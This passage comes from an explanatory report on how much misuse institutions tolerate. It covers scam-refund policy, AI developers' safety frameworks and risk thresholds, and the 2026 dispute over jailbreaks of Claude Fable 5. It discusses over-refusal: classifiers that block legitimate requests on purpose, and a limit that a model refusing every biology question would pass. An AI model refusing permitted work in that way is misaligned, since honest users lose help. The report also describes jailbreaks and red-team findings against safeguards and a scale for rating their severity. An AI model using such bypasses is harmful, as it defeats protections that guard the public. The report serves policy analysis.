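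The regulator also commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which used data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Britain's main instant-transfer system. Frontier compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the duty and left out the months between, when firms were preparing. Losses to scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116, so the drop did not come from people transferring less money.

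Frontier had no comparison group because the duty applied to every firm at once. Its conclusion rests partly on the finding that firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Unusually high rates often fall back without any help, so this pattern calls for caution, as with the New York precincts. But interviews support Frontier's conclusion. Firms outside the old voluntary code, which had the most to lose from the duty, reported the biggest changes, such as new software to detect scams and holds on risky payments. One called the duty "the main driver behind the investment".

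Some of the fraud seems to have moved. Losses on transfers to foreign accounts, which the duty does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimated what this could mean for the overall balance:

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses so far | +73 |
| Likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report | +18 |
| Rise in foreign transfers, if the duty caused all of it | −39 |
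| Firms' extra spending on prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

Frontier thinks the true benefit is higher, because scams would probably have increased without the duty. The table also leaves out victims' distress and the inconvenience to honest customers when firms delay their payments. On these figures, the duty roughly paid for itself in its first year but fell far short of eliminating scams.

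UK Finance, the banking trade body, appeared to report the opposite. Its figures show that losses to these scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). Frontier explains that UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the losses in the 2025 total probably date from before the duty. When Frontier counted by the date of the claim and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed. Frontier could not yet tell whether investment scams had fallen.

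Refunds have become more common, but many losses are still not refunded. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. Frontier found that the refunded share of all confirmed losses rose from 54% to 65%. Its figures include payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the duty does not cover. The share refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across firms. Total refunds hardly changed because losses fell.

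There is little sign so far that people are taking less care with their money or inventing scams to claim refunds, though both were obvious worries. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and 0.5% by value because the customer had lied, although some firms suspect more lying than they can prove. Only 24% of consumers knew about the duty in January 2025, so behaviour could still change as more people learn of it.

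The consumer group Which? criticises the government for leaving technology companies out. About 69% of these scams, accounting for 30% of the losses, begin on online platforms. A platform can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sees it, but it does not pay a share of the refund. The regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to the duty, including yearly data collection on the platforms scammers use, and to announce its decision in May 2027.

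### Conditions for near-zero tolerance

Near-zero tolerance is most workable for known abuse images. The law defines them clearly, since almost nobody outside law enforcement has a legitimate reason to hold one, and software can recognise copies cheaply with very few mistakes. Software makes far more errors in finding new images, which are just as illegal. Money laundering is harder both to define and to detect, because the crime depends on where the money came from, and a criminal's transfer may look exactly like an honest one. Officers can easily arrest people for minor disorder, but they may be spending their time on the wrong part of the problem.

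Clear rules and accurate detection are not enough if nobody has both the means and the motive to prevent the harm. Police want to stop scams but usually learn of them after the money has gone. Banks already could delay suspicious payments, and the refund duty gave more of them a financial reason to do so. Platforms can remove many scams but still have much less to lose from them.

Companies should also have a motive to avoid acting against innocent people. A seller loses the sale when it rejects a genuine card payment, so it has a reason to keep its checks accurate. A bank that overlooks a launderer may pay billions, but one that closes an innocent person's account usually loses little business. Google lost almost nothing when it locked out the father in San Francisco. If a government wants companies to pursue every case, it could give people a quick independent appeal and make companies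 pay compensation when they are wrong, so that excessive caution also costs them money.

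## How AI developers state the misuse they will accept

A biology student and a would-be terrorist may ask an AI model the same question about how to grow a virus, so a developer that blocks the question to avoid helping the terrorist also fails the student. Developers try to tell such users apart with safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect misuse. They train models to refuse some requests, restrict the riskiest features to vetted customers, and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. Many also use classifiers, like those used to find abuse images, to block requests and answers that look harmful. Some misuse gets past all of these safeguards, so developers have to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release a model.

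At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish how they would decide what misuse to accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve that had done so and six that had not. These documents, usually called safety frameworks, deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks. Companies handle ordinary crime under separate usage rules, so the frameworks set no limit on how much fraud, for example, people may commit with a model.

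### Three ways to describe the danger

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be, as HSE's limit for industrial disasters does. An AI developer could, for example, refuse to release a model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000.

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, used as a proxy for risk. For example, one threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A developer can still release a model that crosses such a threshold, but only with stronger safeguards.

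OpenAI's Astra model is an example of a capability threshold in use. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, partly because of this evidence and partly because of a recent security incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model the company had placed there. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

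Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. A model that repeats a textbook's instructions for making a poison adds little risk. A model that can help a novice find out why an attempt failed adds more, because a textbook cannot diagnose a failed attempt.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Risk thresholds directly address the harm people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Capabilities are easier to test, but a dangerous capability does no damage unless someone wants to misuse it and can get past the safeguards. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

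### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Siméon Campos and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to connect these steps, based on practice in nuclear power and aviation. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, the largest risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. It then chooses measurable signs of danger, called key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory skills. Finally, it decides how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches a given score, and measures their performance with key control indicators.

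In an invented example, a developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that a model without safeguards would raise the chance to 1 in 200 once it could solve laboratory problems as well as a trained virologist. The developer therefore treats a test score equal to a virologist's as the sign of danger. To bring the chance down to 1 in 10,000, the safeguards have to prevent 49 of every 50 attacks. The developer might then require that testers posing as attackers fail to get past the safeguards at least 49 times out of 50, or 99 times out of 100 to leave a safety margin. If the safeguards cannot reach that level, the developer should pause.

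The required protection depends heavily on the analysts' estimate. If the true chance without safeguards were 1 in 20, the safeguards would have to prevent 99.8% of attacks. A developer that skips the first step cannot tell whether stopping 49 attackers out of 50 is too strict or too lax. It has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can only guess that level from its safeguards.

### What five developers call unacceptable

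None of the five developers compared here publishes the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept, but some say how large a catastrophe they have in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, and the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* it has for its legal duties may define catastrophic risk differently.

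Anthropic gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives examples such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Besides the threshold for known weapons, it has one for new chemical or biological weapons that could be as harmful as Covid-19 or worse. A model reaches this second threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to Becker's approach than to HSE's, because large enough benefits could in principle justify any remaining risk.

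In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches a critical level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources cause additional harm "at severe scale", but Google does not say how many deaths would count as severe. In April 2026 it added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have tried such misuse before, and what other companies' models can do. It admits that these assessments often involve subjective judgement.

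Meta sets its limits by describing particular disasters. In one that Stelling and colleagues quote from the framework they assessed, a model carries out an entire attack on a large company's well-protected network without human help. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the limit depend on marginal risk, because a model does not meet the condition if a rival's model would serve the attacker equally well.

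| Developer and date of framework | Size of harm | Example of a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic, in the plain meaning | Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without guidance |
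| Google, April 2026 | Severe, with no figure | Helping attackers with modest resources to carry out a severe biological attack |
| Meta, 2025 | Described through scenarios | Automating an attack on a well-protected company network |
| xAI, June 2026 | Significant or severe, with no figure | Helping someone to make a chemical warfare agent |

### One answer in twenty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to publish a number. According to xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework concentrated on events that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the answer rate but adopted California's legal definition of a catastrophe, which starts at death or serious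 injury for more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage.

The company had written the test questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In Campos and colleagues' terms, the answer rate measures protection. It is not a risk tolerance, because xAI never explained how the rate related to 100 deaths. The harm at a given rate could vary widely, depending on how many people ask, which questions get through, whether the answers are correct and whether people could have found them through a web search anyway.

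The number of attempts people can make also matters. Suppose a model answers 5% of restricted questions, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of success. Someone who needs answers to ten questions and tries each one 20 times has about a 1% chance of getting all ten. With 100 tries at each, the chance is about 94%. In practice, a filter that blocks a question will often block its rewordings too, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps asking, but the answer rate reflects neither effect.

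*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, also pointed out that xAI did not say whether it measured the rate with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A model could refuse nearly every question asked without a jailbreak and still answer most of them for someone who had copied one from the internet.

The limit also did not protect honest users from needless refusals. The test included harmless questions, but xAI set no maximum for the share of them that a model could refuse. A model that refused every question about biology and chemistry would have passed, although it would have been useless to the student.

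The figure no longer appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June. xAI now says it considers the scale and probability of harm, reviews "risk tiers" and adds safety margins, but it gives no values for these. The old figure was a poor guide to harm, but outsiders could at least have tested a model against it. They could also see when xAI dropped it, whereas a company can relax an unstated standard without anyone noticing.

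### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, assessed all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

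Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI was second at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using known methods.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. One criterion for this score required only a clear statement of the most risk a company would accept, which could be a written scenario rather than a probability. The difficulty of estimating probabilities therefore cannot fully explain the low scores.

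These scores measure what companies wrote down, so they are weak evidence of how safe the models are. A company could earn credit for a threshold that was far too high, or for a promise it later broke. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the evaluation. SaferAI had also helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic, Google and xAI have all revised their frameworks since, so their scores may have changed.

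The evaluation does not separate problems that companies could fix now from those that need more research. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three groups: those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to apply what experts already agree on. They found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Making such a list seems possible today, but estimating how often each kind of misuse would succeed is much harder.

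### Estimating the risk that remains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Google requires one before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. OpenAI would also like to have safety cases for training, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as something to build towards, because AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

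Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2025) set out a hypothetical safety case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In it, a developer hires experts to attack its safeguards and records how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would make that effort, and how much more likely they would be to succeed in causing harm with the model's help. After release, it updates the estimate as people discover new jailbreaks.

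The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 200 people a year want to carry out a mass attack. Each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without the model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with its full help. A successful attack kills 500 people on average. The hired experts need about 40 days to get past the safeguards, and the developer guesses that 5% of the 200 would persist that long.

| Situation | People who get the model's help | Expected attacks a year | Expected deaths a year |
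|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Model without safeguards | 200 | 0.200 | 100 |
| Model with safeguards, 5% persist | 10 | 0.029 | 14.5 |
| Model with safeguards, 20% persist | 40 | 0.056 | 28 |

The developer estimates that the safeguards remove 95% of the risk the model would otherwise add, leaving a marginal risk of 4.5 expected deaths a year. If 20% of attackers persist, the marginal risk is 18 expected deaths a year, four times as high. The developer can measure how long its experts take, but it has very few real cases from which to learn how soon attackers give up. Raman and colleagues noted the same problem with estimates for rare catastrophes.

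The calculation also shows the value of fixing jailbreaks quickly. If someone publishes a jailbreak that lets 80% of attackers through and the developer takes a month to fix it, that month adds almost six expected deaths, more than the safeguarded model adds in a normal year. Tests before release cannot show how fast the developer will react.

Even if the estimate is perfect, the developer needs to know how many expected deaths a year it will tolerate before it can judge whether 4.5 is acceptable, and the published frameworks do not specify this.

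### Measuring against rivals

Developers have good reason to consider marginal risk. If a developer had to answer for everything a criminal could do with its model, it would have to block facts that are in any library. That would deprive students of useful answers and barely hinder criminals.

Comparing a model with other available tools becomes difficult when those tools are rival AI models. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

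Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI. Developers release a series of models, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last, and attackers always use the most useful one. Every developer's rule allows a release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added, compared with rivals' models | Added, compared with no AI |
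|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Second | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Fifth | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Tenth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

Every developer has followed the rule, but the risk has doubled. If they had all measured risk against a world without AI, the second model would have failed and the risk would have stayed at 1.1%.

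A comparison with rivals can also hide a risk that two developers create together. Suppose two equally capable models have weak safeguards, and the chance of an attack is 2% if either is available and 1% if neither is. Withdrawing only one would not change that chance, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the two models together add one percentage point.

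Some current thresholds have a fixed baseline. Google defines its critical levels for misuse relative to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new weapons. Those definitions will not change as models improve. But Google can still consider rivals when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. In the example, the tenth model would count as dangerous, but Google could release it anyway because the ninth was already public.

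With a fixed starting point, a developer may have to hold back a model even though a rival already sells an equally dangerous one, losing customers without making anyone safer. Anthropic once accepted this drawback and committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances.

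Whether this argument holds for misuse depends on how attackers behave. Suppose 60 of 100 would-be attackers use a careful developer's model, which stops 95% of them, and 40 use a careless rival's, which stops half of them. Then 23 get help. If the careful developer withdrew and its users all moved to the rival, 50 would get help, so its presence makes people safer. But determined attackers may try one model after another until one works. In that case, about half would get help whether or not the careful developer stayed in the market.

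Anthropic has set some limits on its use of the argument. It promises to say openly when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. It also plans to keep its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

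For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay if necessary when it has a clear lead or when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes no such promise when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the accepted risk is most likely to rise.

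## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government overruled an AI developer's decision about how much misuse to accept. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, and had said publicly that people would probably get around some of its safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to withdraw the model for all users.

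### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, because the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

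| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order |
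| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but it took the report to the White House. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials. It quotes a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

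The written order came that afternoon and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it blocked access for all users. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

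### What each side thought the standard was

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's account the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and would lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He thought a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

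In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic disputes part of this, saying that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details. But both accounts imply that Anthropic left the model running until the order arrived.

The company set out its case that evening in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It suspected that no developer could currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It had therefore tried to ensure that any jailbreak would be either narrow or very hard to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that treating every developer this way would "essentially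 halt all new model deployments".

Sacks and Anthropic were describing different standards. One was a duty to repair known bypasses, which a company can meet, and the other was a ban on all bypasses, which no company can meet. The first standard becomes close to the second if a model has to stay offline during each repair. If researchers found one narrow jailbreak a month and each took as long to resolve as this one did, the model would be unavailable more than half the time.

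The Commerce Department's own scientists had evidence that the second standard is impossible to meet. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proved that no fixed set of guardrails can hold against every prompt from an attacker who adapts. Vassilev works at the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the proof on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Intuitively, people can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, and a finite set of rules cannot anticipate them all.

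The proof supports Anthropic's claim that developers can't eliminate every bypass. It doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell, because finding a bypass could take an afternoon or years. NIST concluded that developers should keep monitoring and updating their safeguards, which is close to what Sacks said he wanted.

### Could other models do the same?

Much of Anthropic's case was about marginal risk. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws from Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

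Some outsiders who read Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research. She thought the model had given the sort of help defenders need. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for the Wall Street Journal, told PBS NewsHour that many security experts who had seen the report considered the order an overreaction. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

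Other experts give reasons for caution. CNAS said the severity of the jailbreak was contested. It noted that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had also got past Fable 5's safeguards, within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, so it evidently did not count the institute's result as one. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, warns in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to play down what outside researchers find. He says that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are.

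An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because none was as capable as Mythos. On this reasoning, it matters little that a weaker model could find the same few flaws, because whoever got those answers out of Fable 5 might be able to get more dangerous ones. Fox Business reported that the companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, while Anthropic said they had reached none that were unique to it. Officials released few details, so most outsiders could not check which account was right.

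### The safety margin

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor because of how it had set Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, two of which are "dual use", meaning the same help is useful to attackers and defenders.

| Group | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
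| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in a program | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers are more likely to catch a harmful request in disguise. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got requests within the margin past the classifiers but did not give access to the model's dangerous abilities.

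Choosing the size of the margin means trading off missed misuse against false positives. In this invented example, people send a model one million cybersecurity requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful.

| Margin | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 10,000 |
| Wide | 10 | 50,000 |
| Very wide | 5 | 200,000 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 40,000 more legitimate ones, or 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the wide margin to the very wide one blocks 30,000 for each. If a blocked request wastes £1 of an honest user's time, the wide margin is worthwhile when a harmful answer does more than £1,000 of damage on average, and the very wide one only when it does more than £30,000. This is again the marginal cost of prevention, here in the form of inconvenience to honest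 users. A developer that fears attacks on power grids should therefore accept many more blocked legitimate requests than one that fears defaced websites.

False positives do less harm in Fable 5 because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. They still do some harm, especially to defenders who need the stronger model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the company Scale AI, counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

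### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

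The benefit of the new classifier depends on whose account of the jailbreak is right. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the change prevented little harm and slowed honest programmers' work. If the technique could have led to more dangerous answers, the change may have been well worth the inconvenience. Either way, the 99% figure covers only one technique, and attackers will look for others.

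The company also promised to give officials earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other conditions. The official reason was a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

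Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle, whatever it thought of the order. It was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and investors would worry that the government could switch off its main product. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. It began to draft one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

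| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work and stays confidential | Is already public |

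The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack as an example of CJS-4, and a textbook database attack copied from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

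Adding up scores can hide a serious danger. A secret technique that reveals one devastating flaw might score 4 for capability gain and nothing on the other axes, the same total as a jailbreak that scores 1 on each axis. The draft therefore allows assessors to raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, when a jailbreak exposes a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

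Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the rating is CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

The lower rating makes sense for Log4Shell because defenders can now find the flaw as easily as attackers can. But the scale has the same weakness as measuring marginal risk against rivals' models. A rating could also fall to zero because a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even if many of the flaws it finds are still unfixed. Models with weak safeguards do exist. In tests with 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues found that the leading model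 with downloadable weights broke the rules 44% of the time, while every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time.

The scale would probably not have settled the June dispute. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak added nothing to what existing tools could do, so it would have been rated CJS-0. Officials who believed that it gave access to Mythos's abilities would have scored it high for capability gain. With an agreed scale, both sides could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but somebody would still have had to run the tests and decide who was right.

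Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but questions who should own them, because outsiders may not trust the results if AI companies maintain the scale that rates their own products. It also points out that the axes don't capture how much more dangerous the same jailbreak is in a system that can act on a company's computers than in a customer-service chatbot. It recommends merging the work with a rival scoring system from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Its author helped found that system, so the recommendation is not neutral. CNAS proposed a different set of four axes, which government agencies would apply themselves.

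In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft, and there was no clear sign that other developers had formally adopted it.

### Which views the two sides relied on

Anthropic argued mainly as an economist would. It weighed the misuse that a larger margin would stop against the usefulness that honest customers would lose, and objected that the recall did far more harm than the jailbreak could. This argument has the same weakness that McKenzie identified in lenders who check too little, since much of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on people who never used the model. Anthropic also argued for limits set openly, proposing a public scale and saying that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

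In his statements, Sacks came closer to rejecting any trade-off. He did not compare the harm from the bypass with the harm from withdrawing the model, and he treated access to a cyberweapon as serious however narrow the route to it. But the government did not act as if it were following an absolute rule. It accepted a fix that stops one technique in over 99% of cases, and it let the model return even though its own scientists had shown that the model could never be perfectly secure. It seems to have wanted less risk and more cooperation, but it never published what level of risk it would accept.

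Some people suspected that the order had more to do with power than with risk. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet that model stayed on sale. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later ranked Fable 5's safeguards among the strongest of the four models tested.

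Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes. Another possible explanation is that officials considered Mythos more capable than its rivals. Weaker safeguards may be tolerable on a less capable model because it could do less harm if misused. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The available evidence isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

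The settlement did not establish how severe a jailbreak must be before the government may withdraw a model, or how long a developer has to fix the jailbreak first. It also set no limit on how many legitimate requests a developer may block. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic itself cut the model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* that a successor, Fable 5.1, came out in September with new safeguards. Anthropic had warned of a halt to releases, which did not happen, but none of its pledges would stop officials from recalling another model over a similar jailbreak.

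## Which kinds of AI misuse should be held near zero

The dispute over Fable 5 was about cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. Kinds of misuse differ in how much harm one success does, whether anyone can undo that harm, and how many honest users a strict safeguard would block. By these tests, the case for near-zero tolerance is strongest for sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, and for help with weapons that could kill thousands of people. Accepting a low level of misuse makes more sense for most cyberattacks and nearly all fraud.

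### Sexual images

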